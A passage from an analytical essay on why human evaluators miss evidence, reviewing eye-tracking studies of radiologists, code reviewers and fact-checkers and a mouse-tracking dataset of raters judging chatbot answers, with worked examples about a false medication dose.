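| Nodules on chest X-rays, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Nodules on chest X-rays, 2004 (one-second cut-off) | None | 35% | 65% |
| Nodules in lung CT | More among scanners | More among drillers | Relatively few |
| Masses in breast tomosynthesis | Minority | Most | Minority |
| Microcalcifications in breast tomosynthesis | About half | About half | Few |
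| Abnormalities in 3D colonography | Almost none | Most | Minority |

These differences are too large to assume that the 30/25/45 split holds for other tasks, such as judging code or AI answers. Even within one task, a single category can cover different kinds of miss. A radiologist can miss a nodule in a CT scan because she never opened the slice that contains it, or because she opened the slice but looked at another part of it. Williams and Drew point out that both count as search errors, although they probably have different causes.

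### Misses after a first finding

Radiologists who find one abnormality become less likely to report another in the same image. The traditional name for this is "satisfaction of search", from the idea that the reader is satisfied with the first finding and stops looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence, and most of the radiology studies go against that idea. In one early test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. In another study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Wu and Wolfe cite a chest X-ray study in which very few of the errors were search errors, 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

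Stopping the search early contributes to missed second targets. In laboratory experiments where people searched for letter Ts among Ls, they had never fixated on about half of the second targets they missed, and those who stopped searching sooner after finding the first target missed more. For some kinds of abdominal X-ray, most missed second findings were search errors.

A first finding can also change a reader's standard for reporting others. Brunyé and colleagues describe research in which finding one lung nodule did not make radiologists worse at detecting others, but did change how willing they were to report them. In later studies with digital chest images, radiologists reported fewer real abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms when an extra abnormality was present, which is what greater reluctance to report would produce. Similarly, a rater who has found one mistake in an AI answer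 may overlook a second, or may notice it but feel that it adds little to the case against the answer.

### Looking at a gorilla without noticing it

The theory behind recognition errors assumes that people can look straight at something and not notice it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five sets of lung CT images, the last of which included a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule and visible on five slices. They then asked increasingly specific questions about whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual. Twenty of the 24 had not noticed the gorilla, and neither had any of 25 people without medical training. In control conditions, people detected it easily.

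*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. On average, those who missed it spent nearly six seconds looking at the slices that contained it and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself.

A radiologist who misses an ordinary nodule may have noticed it and taken it for a blood vessel. But nobody would notice a gorilla in a lung, decide it was normal, and then deny having seen anything odd. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that radiologists can look at something without noticing it, and this evidence doesn't depend on a cut-off for dwell time.

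The gorilla experiment is weaker evidence of how often this happens with real abnormalities. The radiologists were looking for something small, round and white, so a large dark shape was easy to filter out, and they had no reason to expect a gorilla in a lung. In a later experiment with findings that do occur in patients, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest CT scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were searching inside it, so some of them may never have looked at the mass.

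Hults and colleagues object to treating a fixation as proof of noticing. They discuss an experiment in which nursing students monitored a simulated patient going into shock from blood loss. The original researchers used looks at the vital signs to measure noticing. But 26 of the 40 students looked at the relevant signs for at least 200 milliseconds and did nothing about the problem. Failing to act is an imperfect measure too, since a student may notice that blood pressure is falling without knowing what it means.

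### Why one dwell-time cut-off is not enough

Researchers use different cut-offs for how long a radiologist must look at a missed finding before the miss counts as a decision error rather than a recognition error. Kundel and his colleagues used 600 milliseconds in 1978, Wolfe gives about half a second, and Williams and Drew give one second. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for 800 milliseconds and misses it has made a decision error by the first two cut-offs and a recognition error by the third.

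The right cut-off may also depend on the reader. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, found that experts spent less time on nodules than trainees did and, under the usual scheme, made relatively more recognition errors and fewer decision errors. This could mean that experts overlook things that trainees consider, but it could equally mean that experts consider and reject things faster, in which case the cut-off misclassifies their quick decisions as failures to notice.

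Long looks can be misleading in the opposite direction. One group of researchers asked radiologists to talk through their search while reading chest X-rays, to find out whether they were consciously considering an abnormality. Adamo and colleagues report that this method classified a smaller share of misses as decision errors than dwell time did, apparently because some radiologists had looked at an abnormality for a long time without considering that it might be one. But talking also reduced the number of misses after a first finding, probably because it made the radiologists more deliberate, so the method changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

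There may be no natural dividing line between recognition errors and decision errors. Cain, Adamo and Mitroff recorded thousands of searches in a laboratory task and derived a cut-off from the data, which was about a quarter of the value that radiology researchers usually use. They found little sign of two distinct kinds of error on either side of it. Their data fitted better with a model in which evidence builds up gradually while the eyes rest on an object, until there is enough for a decision. In this model, both errors come from the same process being interrupted at different points.

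I put some weight on this result, but the task used simple shapes and more than one target, so it doesn't settle the matter for X-rays.

### Showing readers where they had dwelt

If a long look at a missed nodule means the reader came close to reporting it, showing her where she looked might help. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tried this in 1990. Radiology residents read chest X-rays and then saw them again with a circle around every place they had looked at for more than a second. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, report that performance improved by 16%. The residents found more real nodules without more false alarms. When they took a second look without the circles, they did no better than the first time.

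The circles worked as a cue, with the unusual advantage that they gave no hint from someone who knew the answer. They came from the residents' own eye movements and surrounded healthy spots as well as nodules. Since the image had not changed, the improvement suggests that some of the long looks had not ended in a firm judgment. The method can't correct search errors, though, because it doesn't circle places the reader never looked at.

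Later results are less encouraging. Drew and Williams (2017) and Peltier and Becker (2017) found that feedback about eye movements did not improve visual search. Wu and Wolfe conclude that it helps in some contexts and not in others. They also consider warning radiologists about regions they have not looked at, but point out that skilled radiologists deliberately skip areas where they know abnormalities don't occur. A system that made them look everywhere would waste their time.

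### What a missing fixation shows

The absence of a fixation is better evidence of why a radiologist missed a finding than its presence is. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a study of lung CT scans containing 157 nodules. The radiologists searched only about 27% of the lung on average, and between 14 and 71 of the nodules, depending on the reader, fell outside the searched region. Of 992 correct detections, 990 were within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. That figure overstates a little how much detection depends on looking directly, because a radiologist who notices a nodule in her peripheral vision will normally look at it before marking it. She might also dismiss a spot without looking at it directly.

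People take in a good deal from outside the centre of their gaze. When researchers flashed chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, radiologists classified about 70% correctly. With a quarter of a second per mammogram, radiologists could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. They also beat chance when they saw an image of the healthy breast and the cancer was in the other one. An overall impression can therefore affect radiologists' verdicts even if they never fixate on a lesion.

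How much the reader sees around each fixation also affects what counts as a search error. In one experiment with brief flashes, detection of nodules fell by half at 5 degrees from the centre of gaze. Many studies count only looks within 1 degree of a nodule, while the 1978 scheme allowed 2.8 degrees, which covers an area almost eight times as large. A wider boundary reclassifies some search errors as recognition errors, even though the reader did the same thing. The problem is smaller for written text because people can read letters only in a narrow region around where they are looking.

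Gaze records can therefore put an upper limit on the noticing rate. Suppose that in the fever question, 60% of raters reject the long answer, and nobody rejects it without noticing the false dose. From the votes alone, the noticing rate, d, could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. If an eye tracker shows that only 70% of raters looked at the last paragraph, where the dose appears, d can be at most 0.7. At least 30% of raters then missed the dose, and they cast at least three-quarters of the votes for the long answer. If all the raters looked at the last paragraph, d could still be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, because some may have looked without noticing.

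### When a decision error is a legitimate judgment

Eye tracking shows how long a radiologist looked at a spot, but researchers must also know what the spot is to tell whether leaving it out of her report was an error. Looking at a spot for two seconds and not reporting it is an error if the spot is a nodule, but a correct rejection if it is a blood vessel. In Manning and colleagues' data, about a fifth of correct rejections took longer than a second.

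Most decision errors about nodules are probably failures of understanding. Manning and colleagues suggest that nodules and normal structures can look so alike that radiologists cannot reliably tell them apart. Two radiologists who disagree about such a spot may want the same thing for the patient.

Values matter more when radiologists find something they were not looking for. Wu and Wolfe describe a considerable debate over how to report and manage these incidental findings, many of which turn out to need no action. Mentioning them can cause needless worry and treatment, while leaving out one that proves serious can harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. Suppose two radiologists examine the same small spot and both think it is almost certainly harmless. One reports it, and the other leaves it out to spare the patient further tests. If the spot later proves to be cancer, the second radiologist's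 eye movements will look just like those of someone who misread it, even though she understood the risk and weighed it differently from the first.

The fever question has no scan or biopsy to show which answer is better. Ines looks at the false dose for two seconds, decides that parents will check the packet, and votes for the long answer. The 1978 scheme would class this as a decision error, but she has missed nothing and made no factual mistake. Another rater might look at the same number for just as long, not realise it is ten times too high, and cast the same vote. An eye tracker can't tell the two raters apart, but a researcher could by telling both the correct dose and asking them to vote again.

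## What code reviewers and fact-checkers look at

On most software projects, colleagues check a developer's change before it becomes part of the product. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, report that each reviewer usually reads the change alone, may comment on particular lines, and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for more work. A defect such as a wrong loop condition is on a specific line, so a researcher with an eye tracker can check whether a reviewer who missed it ever looked there, as with a nodule on an X-ray. Running the program can often show whether the defect is real.

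Fact-checkers are harder to study because the evidence they need is scattered across many sources and they often have an opinion about the claim before they start.

### Scanning the whole program first

*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) tracked the eyes of five graduate students as they reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one logical defect, such as a loop that stops a step too early. The students knew there was exactly one and had five minutes to find it.

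Students reviewing code tended to read quickly through the whole program and then concentrate on parts of it. They looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. The researchers timed this first pass, which they called a scan, from the start of the review until the student had read 80% of the lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 times the average, students needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the defect. After longer scans, they found it faster than average.

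Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful scan gives a reviewer several suspicious lines to check, while a hasty reviewer may miss the critical line and get stuck on harmless ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is only 27 usable reviews by five students. Nobody told them how long to scan, so better reviewers may simply scan more carefully. The study also measured how quickly the students found defects, not how often they missed them. They kept looking because they knew there was a defect to find. A reviewer at work doesn't know that and can stop at any time, as Ruth did. Someone who finds a defect slowly in the laboratory might therefore never find it at work.

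*Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (Abid, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2012 replication of the study by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic confirmed the link between scan time and the time it takes to find a defect, and that experts focused on the defects more than novices did. The experts also performed better than the novices despite having shorter scans. A minimum scan time that would flag a careless beginner would therefore also flag a good reviewer who reads fast.

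Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, repeated parts of both designs with 34 people and eight short programs, two of which had no errors. They divided each review into three equal periods and measured how long people looked at the faulty lines. For people with at least five years of programming experience, the median rose from 3.0 seconds in the first period to 10.2 in the second, then fell to 4.0. For the others, it fell from 6.7 to 4.9 to 3.4 seconds, a decline that could be due to chance. Experienced reviewers seem to pass over the faulty line at first and come back to it once they know how the program works. They also found more of the errors, with a correlation of 0.62 between experience and detection.

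### Looking at the faulty line and missing it

Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, used much larger programs. They gave 21 programmers up to eight bug reports from three real projects, which ranged from about 50,000 to 1.4 million lines of code. Each programmer spent one and a half to two hours reading the reports and looking for the lines that caused the bugs, without running the code.

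Programmers who failed to find a bug had still looked at the line that caused it. Those who found it returned to that line or spent longer on it. In the three-way scheme that radiologists use, these failures would be recognition or decision errors, not search errors. It is less clear that looking longer helps, because the extra time could be a result of already suspecting the line.

The programmers also knew that a bug existed and what its symptoms were, which told them roughly where to look. Even so, they spent 75% of their fixations on 25% of the functions they looked at. A reviewer with no bug report has much less to go on, so search errors are probably more common in everyday review.

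Some defects are omissions, so a reviewer can read every line of a program and never fixate on them. One common memory bug, for example, is a missing instruction to release memory that the program no longer needs. An AI answer can likewise leave out a warning. An eye tracker can show that a rater read the whole answer, but not whether she thought about what was missing.

Lopez (*Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, 2025) tested the idea that people understand what they fixate on. He analysed recordings of 30 students looking for errors in short Java programs, and compared heatmaps of where the students with right and wrong answers had looked. The maps looked similar, which he took as evidence that students can look near an error and still pick the wrong line. But a heatmap pools everyone in a group, so it can't show whether a particular student who missed the error had looked at it.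 The statistical test also found differences between the groups in two of the three exercises, and Lopez counts both those differences and the lack of one in the third exercise as evidence against the hypothesis. The results from Smith and colleagues are a much better reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Researchers can also ask reviewers what they were thinking. Uwano and colleagues asked students once while showing them only the code, and most described their strategy in general terms. The comments became much more specific when the students were asked again while watching a replay of their own eye movements over the code. One student said they hadn't checked the condition of a loop. Another said they had assumed an input step was correct because it was written in a typical way. The first comment describes a failure to examine the code and the second a quick judgment about it, but an eye tracker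 alone might record both as short looks. Such accounts can be wrong, since people who learn that they missed something may invent a reason, but they add information that neither the vote nor the gaze record contains.

### Code that reviewers think an AI wrote

If people read according to what they expect to find, changing their expectations should change where they look. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Every passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

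The label made people look longer. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short passages.

The researchers also measured the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on their length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one measure, because a reviewer who reads a passage twice with jumps of the same length has arguably been more thorough than one who reads it once.

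The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted both. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt, either to understand the code or as a specification to check it against, and some looked back and forth between the two. The extra time might therefore have come from having something to compare the code with, or from the highlighting, rather than from suspicion of AI. A label with the same highlighting and a human author's request would have separated these explanations, much as an irrelevant cue does in a cue experiment.

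Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure how many the reviewers found. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how many bugs people repaired. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair 12 bugs in code generated by GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, and told a randomly chosen half where the code came from. Those who were told repaired 58% of the bugs and the rest repaired 45%, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 never realised that an AI had written the code.

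The informed group also searched harder, reported a higher workload and used Copilot more often. So the label may have helped people notice bugs, or it may have led them to use a tool that was good at fixing them. A repair requires both noticing and fixing a bug, so the success rate reflects both, just as a vote reflects both what an evaluator noticed and how they weighed it.

### Urgent changes and senior authors

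In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students six patches (small corrections) for a Java program that draws charts. They varied how they described each patch, calling it high or low priority and its author either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40. The students could read the whole program and had ten minutes per patch to decide whether to accept it.

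Priority affected both how long the students looked and where. They spent an average of 271 seconds fixating on the material for high-priority patches and 236 seconds for low-priority ones. They gave more attention to the relevant tests (short programs that check whether the code works) in high-priority patches and to the relevant code in low-priority ones. The author's experience had no clear effect on total time, but students concentrated more on the relevant code when they thought a senior developer had written it.

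The students' decisions changed less, if at all. They accepted 56% of high-priority patches and 50% of low-priority ones, and judged 70% and 63% of them correctly. They accepted 54% of patches from senior authors and 57% of those from junior authors. None of these differences was statistically significant. But if half of the 222 reviews carried each priority label, the margin of error on the six-point difference in acceptance is about 13 points either way, so the data are compatible with no effect or quite a large one. The students rated high-priority patches as better in overall quality, though 68% said urgency had not affected their decisions.

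The paper warrants some caution because the opening of its methods section and the caption of its first figure describe a different experiment, in which people fixed bugs with help from Copilot or a colleague. The results on priority and experience come from parts that describe the review experiment.

| What reviewers believed | Where they looked | How long they looked | What they concluded | Defects |
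|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this passage | Similar jumps between fixations | Up to 60% longer on complex code | No comparison of verdicts | Not measured |
| Copilot wrote this program | Possibly more at code, relative to comments | No clear comparison | Not applicable to a repair task | Repaired 58%, against 45% |
| The patch is urgent | More at tests, less at the code under review | About 15% longer | Higher quality ratings, no clear change in acceptance | No clear change in accuracy |
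| A senior developer wrote the patch | More at the relevant code | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear change in accuracy |

The labels changed people's reading more reliably than they changed people's verdicts. The shifts in attention may have been too small to affect verdicts, or the experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. None of the studies reports whether a reviewer who looked away from a faulty line because of a label then missed the fault.

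### Overlooked defects and disputes over what to fix

Many disagreements between code reviewers are not about bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite research by Beller and colleagues, which found that most changes developers made after a review improved the code's organisation or documentation, making it easier to maintain. Only a minority affected what the program did.

Suppose two reviewers read a function that converts temperatures by subtracting an unexplained 273.15. One asks the author to name the number. The other also notices it, but thinks every programmer who works with temperatures will recognise it. They value tidiness differently, and running the program won't settle their disagreement. A third reviewer who approves the change without comment may agree with the second, or may not have noticed the number.

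Reviewers can also agree that a bug is real but disagree about whether it should block a change. A test can prove, for example, that a program crashes when a list is empty. One reviewer may refuse the change until the author fixes the crash, while another may accept it because an empty list is very unlikely and the release is already late.

Code review is easier to interpret than a plain vote because reviewers write comments. A reviewer who describes a defect has noticed it, so any later disagreement is about how important it is or whether it is a defect at all. Silence is harder to interpret, but a team can show a silent reviewer the failing test and ask whether she would still approve the change. If she would not, she had overlooked the failure or not foreseen it.

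Reviewers can also look for different things because they apply different criteria. When Yabesi and colleagues asked students what had guided their decisions, about 45% of the answers concerned whether the code worked, 26% its quality and 22% how easy it was to understand. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 12 of the 32 reviewers changed their criteria when code had the AI label. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic.

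The label could also change how people weighed something they had seen. One game developer told Khojah and colleagues that if a human had written strangely complex code, he would assume there was probably a reason for it, but that he found the same complexity suspicious in code by an AI.

### Reading headlines and checking claims

The gaze studies of news cover two different activities. Someone reading a headline sees a claim and reacts to it, while someone checking the claim has to find evidence, read it, decide how reliable it is and combine it with the other evidence.

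*Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) reports an eye-tracking study of 55 people who read 108 news headlines, 72 true and 36 false. People gave significantly less visual attention to the false headlines. The researchers then trained a model to tell true headlines from false ones using only the eye movements. Given one true and one false headline at random, the model would rank them correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

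Less attention to false headlines is a poor indication of missed evidence, because readers can take in a headline at a glance and the evidence for or against it is usually somewhere else. People may have dismissed the false headlines quickly, or those headlines may have been worded differently or covered less interesting topics. A short look at a false headline may even be a sign of good judgment, though it would be worrying if people looked only briefly at a source that disproves it.

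In *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (2022), Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues had 40 people use a mock AI fact-checking system in a laboratory to assess claims about COVID-19. For each claim, the system showed relevant news headlines and its own prediction of whether the claim was true. One version let people adjust the settings behind the prediction, and the other did not. The adjustable version changed how long people spent on different parts of the page, but not how much mental work they reported. People who used it spent the most time rating the claims, followed by reading the news.

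The layout of a checking tool can affect which evidence people read, even when the same evidence is available. Two raters who use different versions might disagree for this reason alone. Longer use of the tool doesn't prove a better check, because a person may spend that time adjusting a prediction rather than reading sources.

In *True or False? Cognitive Load When Reading COVID-19 News Headlines* (2023), the same group used eye tracking to estimate how much mental effort people put into reading headlines that agreed or conflicted with their existing beliefs. With true claims, people worked harder when the headlines gave incorrect evidence and conflicted with their beliefs. With false claims, they worked harder when the headlines gave correct evidence and agreed with their beliefs. Effort was not significantly related to whether people changed their minds.

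In one of the two cases, people put more effort into reading what contradicted them, which doesn't fit the simple idea that people skip such evidence. The extra effort doesn't show that they weighed the evidence fairly, because people can work hard at finding reasons to reject it. The study measured effort while reading, not whether people missed evidence that would have changed their verdict.

### How AVeriTeC handles conflicting verdicts

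Developers of automated fact-checking systems need claims with reliable verdicts and have the same problem with disagreement as chatbot developers. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) describe one way to handle this in *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated.

One annotator breaks the claim down into questions, answers them with evidence from the web, and gives a verdict. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. A second annotator sees only the questions and answers and gives their own verdict. If the two verdicts conflict, a third annotator adds the evidence that seems to be missing before anyone decides again. Annotators agreed on verdicts fairly well, with a kappa of 0.619.

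Suppose the claim is that burglaries in a city halved under its new mayor. The first annotator finds that the official figures did halve, but also that the police had stopped counting attempted burglaries. She calls the claim misleading but forgets to record the change. The second annotator sees only the figures and decides that they support the claim. A vote would be a poor solution, because only one of them knows about the change. Adding a question about how the police counted burglaries gives everyone the same evidence.

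The procedure treats a conflict as a sign of missing evidence, which is a sensible first guess for factual claims, but it can't identify the cause of a particular conflict. Perhaps both annotators knew about the change in counting, and one of them thinks a claim with correct figures should be labeled as supported. More answers won't resolve that disagreement, though they may produce a final verdict if the next person to decide happens to take one side. To find out whether missing evidence caused the conflict, the dataset's makers would have to show the new evidence to the original annotators, not just get a verdict from someone else, and see whether the original verdicts changed.

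### When beliefs steer attention

A simple way to measure attention to opposing views is to record what people choose to read. Knobloch-Westerwick and Meng (2009), in *Looking the Other Way*, asked 156 students for their opinions on issues such as gun ownership and the minimum wage. In a later session, the students browsed an online magazine with articles on both sides while software recorded which ones they opened and for how long. The students had a 58% chance of choosing an article that supported their view and a 43% chance of choosing one that challenged it. They also spent 36% more time on the articles they agreed with.

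The students still read a good deal of material that opposed their views. They were also browsing freely, whereas a paid fact-checker has to justify a verdict and so has a reason to open sources they disagree with. But if the same tendency affects fact-checkers even weakly, those who believe a claim will more often miss the evidence against it.

The code review experiments are better evidence that beliefs cause changes in attention, because the researchers assigned the labels. People who already hold different opinions also differ in many other ways, such as what they know and how fast they read. In the experiments, students who were told a patch was urgent looked at different parts of the program than students who reviewed the same patch without being told so, and that was the only difference between the groups. But a label on a stranger's code creates only a mild belief, and nobody's political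 identity depends on it, so these experiments can't show how strongly a firm conviction affects what a fact-checker looks at.

An evaluator's values can also affect what they notice. If the answer were longer, Ines would have less reason than Paul to read every number, and she might miss a false dose so large that even she would reject the answer. Her vote would then result from missed evidence, but she would have missed it because of her values.

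Noticing evidence and weighing it are then no longer independent. Suppose half the people who check a false claim doubted it beforehand and half believed it. Among the doubters, 90% notice the decisive source, and all who notice it reject the claim. Among the believers, only 50% notice it, and 60% of those reject the claim. Nobody rejects the claim without noticing the source. Then 90% of doubters and 30% of believers reject the claim, or 60% overall.

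An analyst with perfect gaze data could find that 70% of all checkers noticed the source. If she assumes that belief doesn't affect noticing, she will divide the 60% who rejected the claim by 70% and conclude that about 86% would reject it if everyone noticed the source. The true figure is 80%, because the people who missed the source are mostly people who would find it less convincing. A cue that made everyone notice the source would show this, since all the doubters and 60% of the believers would then reject the claim. It would also reduce the gap between the two groups from 60 points to 40. The other 20 points are due to differences in attention, although belief caused those differences.

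The remaining 40 points need not come from values. Suppose a source is four times as likely to report what it does if the claim is false as it is if the claim is true. After reading it, a checker who started out 50% sure of the claim should be 20% sure, and one who started out 90% sure should still be about 69% sure. They have given the same source the same weight and reached opposite verdicts. A cue won't help, because neither has missed anything in the source. A second, independent source that counts as strongly against the claim would help, because it would bring them down to about 6% and 36%, and both would then reject the claim. By contrast, more sources about the correct dose would not settle the disagreement between Ines and Paul, because they already agree on the dose.

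A researcher who runs a cue experiment on contested claims should therefore ask checkers for their views some time before the task, because asking just beforehand may itself make them read more defensively. The researcher should then measure the cue's effect separately for believers and doubters, since an average over everyone could hide a large effect on one group.

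## What raters of AI answers read before they choose

A preference dataset normally records only which answer each rater chose. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 native English speakers online and recorded how they read before choosing. Each person judged ten pairs of chatbot answers for $3, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

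The answers came from a public preference dataset and averaged about 136 words. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items, so raters may well skip more in ordinary work than they did in this study.

### From mouse movements to reading times

PreferRead tracks what raters read with a mouse, because eye trackers are expensive and would require raters to come to a laboratory. *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) introduced this method in psycholinguistics. The software blurs all the text except a small window around the mouse cursor, and people move the window over the words they want to read. They can skip words or go back, as in normal reading.

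The PreferRead software recorded the time whenever the cursor entered or left a character. Adding up the times for neighbouring characters gives the length of each visit to a word. The researchers discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, in which the cursor was probably just passing, and visits longer than 4,000 milliseconds, in which the rater had probably stopped reading. A word's reading time is the total length of its remaining visits. Suppose a rater's cursor crosses the word "dose" in 90 milliseconds, returns for 300, returns for another 250, and then stays there for six seconds while she answers the phone. Her reading time for the word is 550 milliseconds.

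Coverage is the share of words with at least one visit of 160 milliseconds or more. It rarely gets near 100%, because people pass quickly over words like "a" and "the".

The researchers described a rater's path by dividing each item into three sections: the prompt and the two answers. They counted a section as read if the rater spent at least a second there. The length of the path is the number of moves between sections, so reading the prompt, then the long answer, then the short answer gives a length of 2. If the rater goes back to the long answer before voting, the length is 3 and she has re-read a section. A loop means going back and forth between the two answers, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a loop requires one round trip or two.

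Tracking the cursor seems to be a decent substitute for tracking the eyes when people read. The original experiments found that word reading times from the mouse correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same English texts. Oğuz, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian*, had 64 people read Russian sentences, some of which contained grammatical errors. An error added about 80 milliseconds to the time people spent on the affected noun, compared with 66 in an earlier eye-tracking experiment with similar sentences. But most of this evidence comes from short texts. Reading speed also varies, so a fixed cut-off won't suit everyone. Popescu and Nisioi (2025), in *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, found that average times per word ranged from 436 to 604 milliseconds among five readers.

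The cursor is a worse substitute for eye tracking when people look at pictures. In *Saliency Revisited* (2017), mouse data from 90 people was less accurate than eye-tracking data from 15 at predicting where viewers would look. *MouseView.js*, which describes a similar tool, reports that a cursor window works for deliberate viewing but misses reflexive shifts of attention. Those shifts matter little when someone is reading two answers to compare them.

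Blurring the text has an advantage over eye tracking because a rater can't read a blurred paragraph that her cursor never approached, whereas a radiologist may notice a nodule in her peripheral vision. But the window reveals some text on either side of the cursor, so a rater could read a number while her cursor rests on the next word. A researcher checking whether she reached a false dose should therefore count any visit to the sentence containing it, however brief. Like a fixation in eye tracking, a visit doesn't prove that she noticed the dose.

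### Where raters skip

Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues do not define a skipped word, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers themselves. Raters covered an average of 55% of an answer, which would leave about 60 words of a typical answer unvisited, so the count of skipped words must leave out some unvisited words.

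They suspect that raters often recognise the worse answer early and see no need to finish it. Raters could also be rejecting an answer because they never reached its best part.

Missing a false claim near the end of an answer matters more when the rater chooses that answer. If Ruth had rejected the long answer, noticing the false dose would only have given her another reason to reject it. In a rejected answer, noticing an overlooked merit, such as a warning to call a doctor, could change the vote.

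Raters re-read a section in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose in 38% of trials, the rejected answer in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check. If so, raters seem keener to confirm that their favourite is good than that the other answer is bad.

### How reading differs when raters disagree

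Agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of 0.25. The researchers compared pairs of raters who reached the same verdict on an item with pairs who did not. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual because running many tests makes false positives more likely.

| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading a section | More common | Less common | Yes |
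| Looping between the answers | Less common | More common | Yes |
| Average path length | 2.42 | 2.56 | Yes |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | Yes |
| Coverage | 58% | 57% | No |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | Not after correction |

Loops, long paths and slow reading all suggest hesitation. A rater who has missed the only serious flaw in an answer has no particular reason to hesitate, so these results fit better with raters weighing two answers that seem about equally good. But the differences are small and may be due more to the items than to the raters, since a difficult pair could cause both hesitation and disagreement.

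De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. This seems inconsistent with their finding that re-reading was associated with agreement, so looping would make a better flag.

The coverage result counts most strongly against the idea that missed evidence causes most disagreement. If raters disagreed mainly because some of them skimmed, the disagreeing pairs should have read less than the agreeing pairs, but they read almost exactly as much. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the ratings. The data support only the narrower conclusion that skimming was not noticeably associated with disagreement, because raters who miss the same flaw can still agree.

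### Why equal coverage does not rule out missed evidence

The study measured how much raters read, but it could not show whether they read the part that mattered, because nobody had marked the decisive passages in the answers. Skipping one passage can change a rater's verdict while hardly affecting coverage. Suppose that in two-fifths of the disagreeing pairs, one rater skipped a 30-word paragraph that would have changed her vote. At normal coverage, about 17 of those words would have counted as read. An average item had 356 words, so skipping the paragraph would lower her coverage by nearly five points and her pair's average by just over two. Across all the disagreeing pairs, coverage would fall by about one point. The actual difference was one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

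Averages also hide differences within a pair. If Ruth covers 45% of the words and Omar covers 69%, their average is 57%, the same as if each had covered 57%. A better test would be whether the gap in coverage between two raters is larger when they disagree.

Having three raters and two options also complicates the comparison, because at least two raters must agree. When the vote splits two to one, each rater in the majority belongs to one agreeing pair and one disagreeing pair. The two groups therefore contain many of the same people reading the same items, which shrinks any difference between them.

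The measure of overlap comes closer to what is needed, because it depends on which words each rater focused on. It divides the number of words that both raters focused on by the number that at least one of them focused on. Two raters who each focus on 100 words score 0.16 if they share 28 words and 0.13 if they share 23. But this measure weights every word equally, so a rater who misses only the dose will overlap almost perfectly with one who reads everything.

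PreferRead is therefore decent evidence that disagreeing raters are not generally lazier readers, but very weak evidence about how often a rater misses a sentence that would have changed her mind.

### Planting errors at known positions

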